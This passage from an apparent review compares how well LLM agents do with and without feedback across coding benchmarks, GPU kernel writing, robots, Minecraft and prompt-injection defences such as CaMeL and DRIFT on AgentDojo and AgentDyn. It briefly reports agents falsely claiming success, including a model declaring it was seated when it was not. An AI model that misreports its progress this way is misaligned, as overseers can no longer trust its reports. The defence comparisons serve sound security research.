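| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
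| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |

On Verified, the generated tests provided about half of the improvement that the official tests did. On Pro, they provided only 0.7 points, compared with 11.8 from the official tests. Good feedback helped more on the harder Pro problems than on Verified, but an experiment with generated tests alone would have suggested that feedback barely helps on Pro. Tao and colleagues think the generated tests covered too little. Each one focused on one behavior, while a typical Pro problem has three official tests that the repair must newly pass, and the average is over 14. A typical Verified problem has one. Tao and colleagues note that this explanation is unproven because the two sets also differ in other ways.

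The official tests give unrealistically good feedback, because they come from the same test suite that grades the agent and may reveal requirements that the bug report leaves vague. Working programmers have nothing quite like them, although a company with thorough tests for its own code may come close.

The agent behind the 81.5% baseline could also get feedback. It could explore the code, and Tao and colleagues describe ordinary coding agents as free to run their own checks before submitting. The agents with supplied tests also had extra rounds of revision and, for generated tests, the work of a second agent. The gains of 4.2 and 8.2 points on Verified therefore measure the benefit of adding an independent test and the chance to respond to it. They do not contradict the small penalty that Lin and colleagues found for removing the tests that agents choose themselves.

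#### When a bad test is worse than none

The researchers also used the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as the repair agent throughout and varied only the source of the test. They measured how often each source produced a valid test, meaning one that failed on the faulty code and passed on the official repair. Both columns show percentages on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Problems solved |
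|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8 | 65.3 |
| Official tests | – | 69.4 |

When the repair agent was given tests written by its own untrained model, its solve rate was 3.9 points lower than with no supplied test. A correct repair can fail a bad test, which can lead the agent to change it. The agent was allowed to submit a repair that failed the test if it thought the test was wrong, but its solve rate still fell. With better tests, the same agent solved more problems than it did with no supplied test.

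*REAgent* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, concluding that even flawed tests can substantially improve repairs. On average, between 23% and 46% of its generated tests were correct, compared with 13% for a model that wrote tests without extra guidance. The lower end of that range is close to the share of valid tests that hurt Qwen, so accuracy alone evidently does not determine whether a test helps. The outcome probably also depends on whether the agent revises its work whenever a test fails or weighs the failure against other evidence.

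Training also reduced the need for feedback. After Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen repair agent, it solved 68.3% of problems without a supplied test, nearly as many as the untrained agent solved with the official tests. Tests from the trained test agent raised this to 72.6%, a slightly larger gain than feedback had given the untrained repair agent.

### Planning and feedback in code for graphics chips

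The experiments so far vary feedback but don't separate the plan from the work. Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*. Their agents wrote kernels, small programs for graphics chips that should be fast as well as correct. Such an agent usually rewrites a kernel many times, keeping the better versions.

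Removing feedback from a whole run of this kind makes the effect of feedback hard to isolate, because an early difference changes everything that follows. Chong and colleagues instead saved the programs from one run at each generation, or round of rewriting, and asked a model to make only the next rewrite of each. The model either wrote the new code directly or worked from a separate written plan, with or without reports from three tools. A debugger reported faults, an analyzer examined the structure of the code, and a profiler measured how it ran. A rewrite counted as successful if at least one of five attempts worked.

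Chong and colleagues report that writing a separate plan without feedback consistently lowered success, while writing one from feedback raised it. They then gave the planner the same amount of feedback, but from other programs in the same generation, and all four models did worse. Replacing the plan with a page of empty advice mainly hurt the two weaker models.

The scores themselves appear only as curves, but the paper's breakdown of them allows the penalty to be calculated. Let v(∅), v(P), v(F) and v(PF) be the success rates with neither a separate plan nor feedback, with only the plan, with only feedback, and with both. The paper gives feedback's average contribution,

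φ_F = ½[(v(F) − v(∅)) + (v(PF) − v(P))],

and the interaction between planning and feedback,

σ = v(PF) − v(P) − v(F) + v(∅).

The first is the benefit of feedback averaged over agents with and without a separate plan. The second is how much greater that benefit is with the plan. The penalty for an agent that plans separately is therefore

v(PF) − v(P) = φ_F + σ/2.

For agents with a separate plan, this penalty averages 7.5 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 10.5 for Qwen3-235B, the two stronger models, over the eight generations. For agents without one, the penalty is φ_F − σ/2, which averages 7.1 points for Qwen3-235B and −10.6 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the tool reports unless it first turned them into a plan. The penalty for agents with plans ranges from −13 to 33 points in single generations, so only the rough size of the averages is meaningful.

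The same breakdown is less consistent with the paper's claim about planning without feedback. Adding a plan written without feedback raised these two models' success by an average of 0.6 and 6.5 points, although it lowered success in some generations.

The analyzer mostly helped programs compile. The profiler mattered more in later generations, when the remaining problem was speed. The debugger helped little on its own but more when combined with the other tools. A capable model might work out much of the analyzer's report by reading the code, but running times depend on the chip, so an agent has to measure them.

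Without the reports, the model could still read the current program, which was the product of earlier rounds of testing and selection. The 7.5 and 10.5 points are the loss from making one more revision without diagnosis. An agent that had to plan every revision in advance could lose more.

### Penalties in software compared

In the table below, the feedback that Tao and colleagues removed is the supplied test and the chance to revise after it. The last row is the control in which the agents lost tools but no feedback.

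| Study and agent | Feedback removed | Feedback left | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: GPT-4, databases | All results and retries | None | 64.6 |
| Yang and colleagues: GPT-3.5 Turbo, databases, structure supplied | All results and retries | None | 4.9 |
| Yang and colleagues: GPT-4, shell | All results and retries | None | 14.5 |
| Lin and colleagues: Claude Code and Codex | Test runs, by instruction | Reading and searching files | 1.25 on average |
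| Lin and colleagues: Claude Code, Verified | Test runs, by blocking commands | Reading and searching files | 4 |
| Lin and colleagues: OpenCode | Test runs, by instruction | Reading and searching files | 0 on average |
| Tao and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Verified | Generated or official tests | The agent's own exploration | 4.2 or 8.2 |
| Tao and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Pro | Generated or official tests | The agent's own exploration | 0.7 or 11.8 |
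| Tao and colleagues: Qwen3.5-35B, Verified | Tests by the same untrained model | The agent's own exploration | −3.9 |
| Chong and colleagues: two stronger models with separate plans | Reports from three tools | The current program's code | 7.5 and 10.5, calculated |
| Yang, Yu and Desell: Claude Code and Codex | None | All results, through fewer tools | Differences under 3 |

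## Robots, games and navigation with feedback removed

In several experiments, robots lost more without feedback than the few points that coding agents usually lost without test runs, though few of these experiments removed all the feedback. One would expect a larger loss, because a coding agent that isn't allowed to run tests can still read every file in the project, while a robot sees only part of a room from where it stands. The object it needs may be behind a door, and an object it drops may be hard to pick up again.

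In most robots, the planner only names steps such as "pick up the cup", and a separate *controller* turns each step into movements using live camera images. Researchers who remove feedback usually remove it only from the planner, so a robot they call open loop may still adjust its grip when the cup moves.

### Household plans written without seeing the house

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) tested whether language models could plan household chores without further training. Given a task such as making breakfast, GPT-3 wrote all the steps in advance, without seeing the simulated home or the result of any step. People judged 77.9% of its plans correct, but the simulator could carry out only 7.8% of them. A person told to "get the milk" knows to walk to the fridge and open it, but the simulator needed each of those steps spelled out. The researchers then used the simulator's allowed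 commands, but still no feedback, to translate each step into the nearest action it accepted. This raised the share of plans that would run to 73.1%, though fewer plans were correct.

Knowing the starting scene also helps. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) used the same simulator to test a planner that took the robot's surroundings into account while writing the plan. Compared with an earlier method, the share of plans that could run was 310% higher and their correctness was 147% higher. These are relative increases, which look large when the starting figure is low. An open-loop planner can have this kind of information as long as someone collects it before the robot moves.

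### Replanning in Minecraft

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) measured what a planner gains from learning about failures in Minecraft, a game where players gather materials to make the tools they need to gather better ones. The agent, DEPS, wrote its plan with OpenAI's Codex, and a separately trained controller that saw the game screen carried out each step. When a step failed, the planner received a text description of the agent's inventory and situation, explained what had gone wrong, and wrote a new plan. In one run, the agent could not mine iron with a wooden pickaxe, so the planner added a step to make a stone one.

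The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the agent could replan up to the stated number of times. In practice, "No limit" meant seven or eight times before the model ran out of room for text. The last row weights each group by its number of tasks.

| Tasks | Never | Once | Three times | Five times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as a wooden door | 28.6 | 50.6 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
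| Simple tools | 37.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Hunting and food | 15.1 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 62.4 |
| Digging, such as for coal | 15.9 | 17.4 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| Equipment | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 29.2 |
| Complex tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| Iron items | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 15.8 | 27.1 | 35.6 | 41.2 | 48.6 |

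Never replanning lowers the success rate by about 33 points on average. The drop is smaller for hard tasks (12 points for iron items, compared with 51 for basic ones), but only because the agent seldom made iron items even with replanning. Its success rate on iron items was still about 20 times higher with replanning than without. The controller caused many of the remaining failures. In a text version of the game that needed no controller, DEPS completed about 70% of the iron tasks.

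Much of this feedback conveyed the rules of the game. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe in every world, so a developer could put that fact in the prompt, just as supplying the names of a database's tables removed most of the penalty for GPT-3.5. A stronger model might not need the prompt. But no planner can predict the agent's surroundings. The quickest way to make a bed is usually to get wool from a sheep, but if there are no sheep nearby, it is better to kill spiders and make wool from their string. DEPS handled such choices with a selector, a small trained model that used the current scene to estimate how long each available goal would take. Adding the selector raised the average success rate from 39.4% to 48.6%. It is unclear whether the version that never replanned kept the selector, so some of the 33 points may be due to the selector.

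Wang and colleagues also adapted Inner Monologue to Minecraft. This earlier design for robots gives the planner a description of the scene and reports whether each step succeeded. It averaged 21.6%, only about 6 points more than the 15.4% for the zero-shot planning method from 2022, which used the same OpenAI model without feedback. Wang and colleagues argue that knowing that a step failed is often not enough to correct a plan, and that the planner also needs to work out why. DEPS did much better even without its selector, but it used a different model, Codex. Code as Policies, which also used Codex, averaged 25.8%, which suggests that the choice of model explains at most a small part of the gap.

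AdaPlanner, the agent that writes its plan as code and rewrites it when a check fails, gave a similar result in the simulated household of ALFWorld. Its success rate rose with each additional correction it could make, though Sun and colleagues plotted the results without giving exact figures. They also report 91.11% "with feedback" and 93.22% with "no feedback" on MiniWoB++, a collection of small computer tasks. The first figure covers nine tasks in which the environment returns feedback and the second covers 44 other tasks in which it doesn't, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of removing feedback.

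Comparing agents within each group is more useful. RCI, an agent that corrects its next action but keeps its original plan, scored 81.56% on the nine tasks and 92.68% on the 44. AdaPlanner led by 9.6 points on the nine tasks, where it could use feedback to revise its plan, and by 0.5 points on the 44, where it had no feedback. But nine tasks is a small sample, and the two agents differ in other ways. The format of the plan can also matter a great deal. AdaPlanner's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 81% to 46% when it wrote its plans in ordinary language instead of code, although it still received feedback.

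### Outdated plans in a real kitchen

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CLEA*, tested replanning with two real robots, one mobile and one fixed, in a small kitchen. The robots had to find objects, handle them, or do both, and some objects were inside drawers or a refrigerator. Before each action, a critic model used the current camera image to judge whether the action still made sense. If it did not, the planner wrote a new sequence of actions. The baseline agent wrote its whole plan at the start. The researchers call it open loop, although it could replan once after an error.

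Over 12 trials, three for each of four tasks, the paper reports a 67.3% improvement in success rate over the baseline. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, and 12 pass-or-fail trials cannot produce exactly 67.3% either way. The nearest possible difference in percentage points is 66.7, or eight trials out of 12. The baseline failed every trial of the two tasks that combined searching with handling objects.

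The baseline also had no memory of where it had already looked, so feedback was not the only difference. Removing only the critic is a fairer test. The full system's success rate was 42.0% higher than that of the version without the critic, though it is again unclear whether this means percent or percentage points. Without the critic, the robots tried to grasp objects that were not there and to take things from a closed refrigerator.

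The critic rejected 18 actions in all:

| Reason for rejecting the action | Number |
|---|---|
| A belief about the room had proved wrong | 8 |
| The action was unnecessary or already done | 6 |
| The command had the wrong format | 2 |
| The plan could not work | 2 |

In the eight cases at the top, the planner needed an observation. For example, it might have assumed that an object was in the refrigerator when it was somewhere else, and even a better planner could not have known what was behind a closed door. The planner took six unnecessary actions because it overlooked information it already had. A better planner than the Qwen2.5-72B model used here might have avoided most of the other ten errors without further feedback.

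### Knowing when a step is finished

A robot with a working camera can still misjudge its progress. *AdaHVLA* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied robots whose controller is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. In a simulation, a four-legged robot had to follow long directions through several rooms and stop at the right place. The controller alone completed 2.5% of the test routes. Adding a second model to track progress and issue instructions raised this to 22.5%, and letting AI agents rewrite the coordinating software after practice runs raised it to 57.5%.

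The researchers then removed parts of the final system one at a time. They did the same with a simulated robot arm, on easier tasks made up of independent skills and longer tasks in which later steps depended on earlier ones. The table gives their reported success rates in percent.

| Part removed | Navigation | Arm, independent skills | Arm, dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 55.8 | 38.3 |
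| Check that the task is complete | 29.2 | – | – |
| Memory beyond the task and brief progress notes | 33.3 | 53.3 | 22.5 |
| Guidance after a deviation | – | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Clearing of old images | – | 37.5 | – |

Without the completion check, the navigation success rate fell by 28 points. The robot could then end its task at the controller's stop signal even if parts of the route remained. For example, it could stop at a doorway it was supposed to go through. The robot still received every camera image, so the drop measures the effect of losing progress checks, not of losing visual feedback. It may overstate that effect, because the researchers did not let the software adapt again after removing the check.

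Guidance after a deviation made almost no difference on the independent skills but raised success by 15 points when later steps depended on earlier ones. If an arm leaves a part in the wrong position, the next step may be impossible until it is moved. Observations can also do harm. Success on the easier arm tasks fell by 18 points when the system kept old images instead of clearing them. Each figure summarizes 120 attempts at only 40 different tasks, so small differences mean little.

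More capable models also misjudge their progress. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, gave ten models access to simulated homes, laboratories and robot arms, with feedback as they worked. OpenAI's Astra had the highest success rate on planning tasks, at 80.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on moving objects with a robot, at 47.8%. No model completed any of the eight tasks that required a simulated person to sit down. In seven of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 centimeters of the seat and gave the command to sit. In one case it declared that it was seated and stopped, but the test's check showed that it was not.

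Their tests also show that recovering from an error message is easier than recovering from a physical mistake. In one set, the models wrote code to make a robot arm achieve five goals in a row. Of 100 attempts, 65 included a coding error. The models later ran code without an error in 62 of these, but completed all five goals in only three. An error message helps a model fix its code, but the code can run without errors while the gripper is empty. In another test, a DeepSeek model brought the gripper to within 3 millimeters of its intended position, but four later checks showed that it still was not holding the object.

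Agents recovered when they noticed what was missing and restored it. In one sequence, a block that the DeepSeek model was trying to carry ended up back near the surface. The model spent rounds 17 to 27 retrieving it, then went on to the stacking step and finished in 37 of its 40 rounds. Opus completed the same sequence in 18 rounds. A fixed plan would have moved on to stacking without a block in the gripper. In a household task, Gemini 3.8 Flash put a clean bar of soap in an object called "Bathtub" and saw that the task was incomplete. It then moved the soap to "BathtubBasin" and succeeded, while DeepSeek left the soap where it was and failed. Huang and colleagues never withheld feedback, so their results don't measure the effect of removing it, but they do show how much feedback current models leave unused.

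### Looking less often

In all the robots described so far, the controller still received feedback as it acted. *Action chunking* limits this feedback too. The controller predicts several movements from one set of images and carries out some or all of them before it uses new images, which amounts to a short open-loop plan inside a closed loop.

Acting blind for short stretches can help a robot that learned by copying people, because it makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to drift away from the situations in its examples. If the agent in the earlier 50-step calculation moved in blocks of five, it would make only ten decisions, and its chance of making no mistakes would rise from 36% to 82%. This assumes it can predict five movements as reliably as one. If the error rate for a whole block is nearly 10%, the benefit disappears.

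Blocks can also make movement smoother. Suppose people sometimes reached around a cup to the left and sometimes to the right. A robot that decides again at every moment may switch between routes and hit the cup. A block keeps it on one side for a while. With blocks, the robot also pauses less often to wait for a large model to respond.

Long blocks fail because the images used to choose them become outdated. If the wheels slip by one centimeter with each movement, a robot that looks every time can correct the slip at once, but one that moves in blocks of five movements can be five centimeters off before it notices. When the robot turns, it may also face something that was not in view when it chose the block. The best block length therefore depends on how quickly the scene changes and how accurately the robot moves.

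Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive-Horizon Action Chunking*, varied how many movements a simulated robot made between observations. The robot had to find an object in an unfamiliar building and stop within 25 centimeters of it. Its controller always predicted five movements but normally carried out only the first before looking again. The researchers ran the same 1,000 searches with longer blocks of movements and with two additions, which the table includes.

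| Movements between looks | Success (%) | Calls to the model | Movements made |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30.6 | 45,286 | 45,286 |
| Up to three | 25.2 | 39,683 | 96,883 |
| Up to five | 21.4 | 33,814 | 116,014 |
| Up to five, with extra looks | 23.0 | 29,811 | 94,369 |
| Up to five, with a correction at the stop | 29.4 | 33,814 | 116,943 |
| Up to five, with both | 29.6 | 29,811 | 95,328 |

Blocks of five movements lowered the robot's score by 9.2 points. They reduced calls to the model by only 25%, because the robot made 2.6 times as many movements. With the same number of movements, the reduction would have been about 80%. The robot still received some feedback during a block, and abandoned the block if it hit something or failed to move forward. It averaged about 3.4 movements per look.

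The correction at the stopping point recovered 8 of the 9.2 points without a new image or a call to the model. When the controller decided to stop, the software averaged the nearby positions the robot had recently visited and moved it up to 25 centimeters toward that point. This worked because the robot had often reached the object and gone past it. When Gong and colleagues added the correction to the version with extra looks, it made 82 failed searches succeed, and in 80 of them the robot had already been within 25 centimeters of the target. Even a simple step backward raised the success rate from 23.0% to 26.4%.

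Extra looks helped much less, recovering only 1.6 points, although they also reduced the number of calls. The software triggered them when the next movement led toward a view that had changed, when the controller predicted that it had arrived, or when the way ahead seemed blocked. The remembered positions came from the robot's own movements, so the correction still relied on a kind of feedback, and a robot that recorded nothing could not have used it. The researchers did not test a robot that looked after every movement and used the correction. Such a robot might have scored above 30.6%, which would mean that the blocks lowered the score more than they appear to.

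The method worked less well when the robot had to follow written directions and stop within 3 meters of the destination. The full system, with extra looks and the correction, made 65% fewer calls than the robot that looked after every movement, but its success rate fell from 57.0% to 46.2%. A final move of 25 centimeters would rarely matter with such a large target area. The failures probably came from wrong turns, which a short step back would not fix.

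Rules for choosing when to look can also do worse than looking on a fixed schedule. On the full set of 3,000 object searches, the robot that looked after every movement succeeded 32.2% of the time. Gong and colleagues adapted five existing methods that vary the length of a block or choose between predictions, and their success rates ranged from 7.1% to 26.2%. Gong and colleagues' own system succeeded 31.5% of the time with a third fewer calls, but it took longer routes.

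They also drove a small wheeled robot toward furniture and backpacks in a real building, with 40 runs for each method. The robot succeeded in 14 runs when it looked after every movement, 16 when it made blocks of up to three movements without looking, and 18 with the full system. These differences are too small to rank the methods, and results varied widely by task. With blocks of three, the robot reached a sofa in none of ten runs, compared with six when it looked every time, but it found a backpack near a doorway in six runs, compared with one. Overall, blocks of three nearly halved the number of calls to the model, from 687 to 357, with no loss in total successes that a test of this size could detect.

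## How many tasks require a change of plan

Part of the variation in the measured penalties comes from the choice of tasks, as it did at the locked door, where the plan with a blank failed only when the sheet sent the agent to reception. Let s be the share of tasks that need a change of plan, p₁ the average feedback penalty on those tasks, and p₀ the average penalty on the rest. Then

total penalty = s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₀.

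A robot experiment in *AEROS* (2026) is a simple case of the formula. The alignment step had a 30% chance of failing. A robot that planned again after every step succeeded in all 100 trials, and one that kept its original plan succeeded in 70. With s at 0.3, p₁ at 100 points and p₀ at zero, the formula gives a loss of 30 points, which matches the observed difference. If the alignment had failed only 5% of the time, keeping the original plan would have lowered the success rate by about 5 points.

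### AgentDojo's mix of tasks

Many tests of isolated planners use AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted only six that need planning during the task, so their share, s, is 6/97, or 6.2%. In a more typical task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a named file, and the agent can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money. An agent that failed all six would lose at most about 6 percentage points on them, even compared with an agent that had full feedback and solved every one.

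The total penalty depends heavily on the share of tasks that need a new plan. Suppose the penalty is 50 points on those tasks and 2 points on the others. With AgentDojo's share of 6.2%, the total is about 5 points. It would be 11.6 points if a fifth of the tasks needed a new plan, and 26 if half did. All of these inputs except the 6.2% are invented for illustration.

The count of six also depends on what counts as a change of plan. Costa and colleagues label roughly a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as data dependent, meaning that no fixed sequence of actions always works. One of their examples asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. A plan with one branch can handle this. Their wider count therefore suits a design that allows no branches, while the count of six is closer to the number of tasks a branching plan would fail. Plans for AgentDojo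 seem to need little foresight. Those that Foerster and colleagues examined had about five tool calls and four branches on average, and only 14% of the branches depended on an observation.

The total penalty can be high even when s is low, because p₀ can be large. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that receives only the names of stored results and has no second model to read them. Weighting their GPT-4o scores by the number of tasks in each part of AgentDojo gives a success rate of about 46%, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent, a penalty of 36 points. The six tasks in the narrow count can account for at most 6 of those points, and those in the wider count for at most about 20. The rest must come from tasks whose steps were known in advance. For example, an agent asked to summarize some emails and send the summary can plan every step in advance, but it cannot write the summary if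 nothing in the system can read the emails.

### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test the tasks that AgentDojo mostly lacks. It has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Every task requires the agent to plan as it works. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps across 1.4 in AgentDojo. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party that the agent must read to finish.

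Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, describe a shopping task from the benchmark in which a user liked a shirt and wants to buy it again. A successful run goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent opens the order history and finds the product number of the shirt.
2. It adds the shirt to the cart and tries to check out.
3. The shop replies that the account must be verified first, and that it has emailed a one-time code.
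4. The agent opens the inbox, finds the code and submits it to the shop.
5. It checks out again, and the purchase goes through.

A planner that sees only the request would probably write only steps 1 and 2, because the request doesn't mention email and the email with the code doesn't exist until the agent tries to pay.

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on these tasks, alone and with several defences against prompt injection. Three of the defences settle something in advance and a fourth adjusts as it goes:

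- *CaMeL* is an isolated planner that turns the request into a program before it sees any data.
- *Tool Filter* chooses at the start which tools the agent may use and removes the rest.
- *DRIFT* writes an initial plan with limits on the agent's actions, and a checker decides whether to allow departures from it.
- *Progent* sets rules for the use of each tool and updates them during the task.

With GPT-4o and no attacks, the undefended agent solved 53.3% of the tasks, DRIFT 30.0%, Tool Filter 8.3% and CaMeL none. CaMeL also solved none with the other eleven models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in the remaining conditions, again without attacks. Li and colleagues list no attack-free score for DRIFT with Kimi K2.5.

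| Model | No defence | Tool Filter | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7 | 1.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
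| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 18.3 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.7 | 0.0 | 28.3 | – |

A benchmark's mix of tasks can hide how much a defense lowers an agent's success rate, as results for DRIFT show. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo the system kept success rates steady or raised them with some models, and that with GPT-4o mini it beat CaMeL by 18.9%. On AgentDyn, DRIFT with GPT-4o mini solved 18.3% of the tasks, 28 percentage points fewer than the model solved without a defense. Hao Li led the work on both DRIFT and AgentDyn, so the researchers did not pick AgentDyn to make their own system look good.

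DRIFT lowers scores by an average of 22 points across eleven models, but its effect ranges from a 60-point loss for GPT-5.1 to a 13-point gain for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5.1 solved 37 tasks undefended and one with DRIFT, while the older GPT-4o solved 18 with DRIFT. A better model is unlikely to be that much worse at planning, so a poor fit between GPT-5.1 and DRIFT's software is a more likely cause, although Li and colleagues do not investigate it. GPT-4o's score fell 35 points with DRIFT on shopping tasks, which are the longest, compared with 15 on GitHub tasks and 20 on daily life tasks.

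### What CaMeL's zero does and does not show

AgentDyn's results estimate only p₁, because Li and colleagues made every task need a change of plan. If AgentDojo's mix of tasks were typical, a design that lost all of GPT-4o's 53.3 points on tasks that need a change of plan, and nothing on the others, would lose about 3 points overall. CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn is therefore compatible with the view that most tasks can be planned in advance, but it is evidence against using CaMeL on the rest.

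The helpful instructions in every task are a second difficulty, separate from the need to replan, and they hurt even agents with no fixed plan. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a filter called ProtectAI, which screens tool results for suspicious instructions. This agent also solved no tasks, although it still chose each step after taking the last one. The filter could not distinguish a request to log in from a planted instruction.

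Some of the other low scores come mostly from strict permissions and have little to do with planning. An agent under Tool Filter sees every observation from its remaining tools and can change its plan at any time. It fails because the filter has removed tools that looked irrelevant at the start, such as the inbox in the shirt task. Progent's permissions are flexible, but Li and colleagues found that it had trouble setting them correctly when there were many tools, and that its errors built up until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

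Li and colleagues blame CaMeL's score on its static program. That is plausible for some tasks, such as one where the user asks the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a repository, which resembles the earlier request to do what Maria asks. But a CaMeL program can contain branches, and a planner that knew how the shop worked could add one for the emailed code. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) classify only 12 of the 60 tasks as leaving the action itself to what the agent reads, so it is surprising that CaMeL also failed the other 48 with every model. They also note that CaMeL needs extensive permission rules written for each part of AgentDyn.

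The set-up may explain some of CaMeL's failures. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL needs to be told the format of each tool's results, because it must write code to handle them before it has seen any. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the first result. AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit the formats, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added them, as CaMeL's own developers had. Li and colleagues say they used CaMeL's official code and told the agents not to stop for the user's confirmation, but they don't mention adding formats. If the formats were missing, some of CaMeL's failures would have come from poor documentation, which a developer could fix once for each tool.

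Summers and colleagues got a similar ranking when they reran nine defences on AgentDyn with Qwen3 235B. CaMeL, DRIFT and Tool Filter all had low success rates. Their own agent, which works step by step and receives an explanation whenever the software blocks an action, completed 61% of the tasks. These runs included prompt injections, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. DRIFT's low score also conflicts with the table, where it was the best of the four defences with this model. CaMeL's poor result on AgentDyn has now been repeated, but the size of DRIFT's penalty is less certain.

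CaMeL does much better on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which a lead agent hands parts of the work to four specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on 112 of these tasks. They supplied the formats and switched off the permission rules, which makes this a cleaner test of planning in advance than AgentDyn. CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In this version, the lead agent could include one specialist's findings in the next one's instructions, so later plans could still respond to earlier results. A stricter version that prevented this lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

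Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a specialist could not find data for the machine or dates the user named and sent back data for similar ones instead. The lead agent's program then carried on because it did not check for substitutions.

Nobody has counted how many AssetOpsBench tasks need a change of plan, but we can estimate a rough lower limit from the 13.4-point penalty. If more than half of it came from such tasks, they make up at least 7% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because the agents would have failed some of those tasks even with full feedback.

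### A test with newer models and several kinds of obstacle

AgentDyn's main results come from four older models. Li and colleagues chose them because newer ones had probably seen common attacks in training, a reason that doesn't apply to the runs without attacks. The appendix adds eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but later models might write better plans. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a smaller benchmark called Cintra. Each of its 14 tasks contains an obstacle that the request doesn't mention. For example, one user wants a quarterly revenue figure that appears only on a web page for investors, and another wants a list of failing tests from a program that crashes halfway through a full run.

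A lead agent plans the work and assigns it to six others, such as one that browses the web and one that writes code. Mallick and colleagues compared three ways of running this team:

- *Magentic-One* reads every reply in full and chooses the next step.
- *Kaer* starts from a short plan and revises it only when a step fails. Its planner learns the reason from a fixed list, such as "information not found", and never reads the agents' own words.
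- *ControlValve* reads the replies but must obey limits set before the task starts, on the order in which agents may act and on what they may be told to do.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, without attacks. Each system attempted each task five times.

| Obstacle | Magentic-One | Kaer | ControlValve |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent or tool fails | 96 | 92 | 48 |
| The necessary steps are unknown | 80 | 44 | 44 |
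| The place or form of the data is unknown | 100 | 55 | 75 |
| All tasks | 91.4 | 64.3 | 54.3 |

Every task here needs a change of plan, as in AgentDyn, yet ControlValve, whose limits are fixed in advance, solved more than half of them. It lost 37 points, much less than CaMeL's total loss. But ControlValve also has more feedback than CaMeL, because it still reads every reply and can choose another agent within its limits. When Mallick and colleagues removed the rules about instructions and kept the fixed order of agents, success rose to 75.7%, so the order alone lowered success by about 16 points and the rules lowered it by another 21.

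p₁ also varied with the kind of surprise. When a tool failed, Kaer lost only 4 points, since it could usually try again knowing only the type of failure. When the data was somewhere unexpected, it lost 45 points, because the message "information not found" gave it no clue where to look next. A set of tasks with many broken tools and a set with many missing files could therefore have the same s but very different total penalties.

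The pattern held only partly with other models. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 78.6% of runs with full feedback, 65.7% under Kaer and 34.3% under ControlValve. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 84.3% of runs with full feedback, but did worse under Kaer (41.4%) than under ControlValve (54.3%). In about a third of Kaer's failures with DeepSeek V4 Pro, every agent reported success but the answer was wrong. Kaer replans only after a reported failure, so it did not replan in these runs. There were only 14 tasks, so the difference between always solving a task and never solving it changes a system's success rate by about 7 points.

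### The mix of tasks in real use

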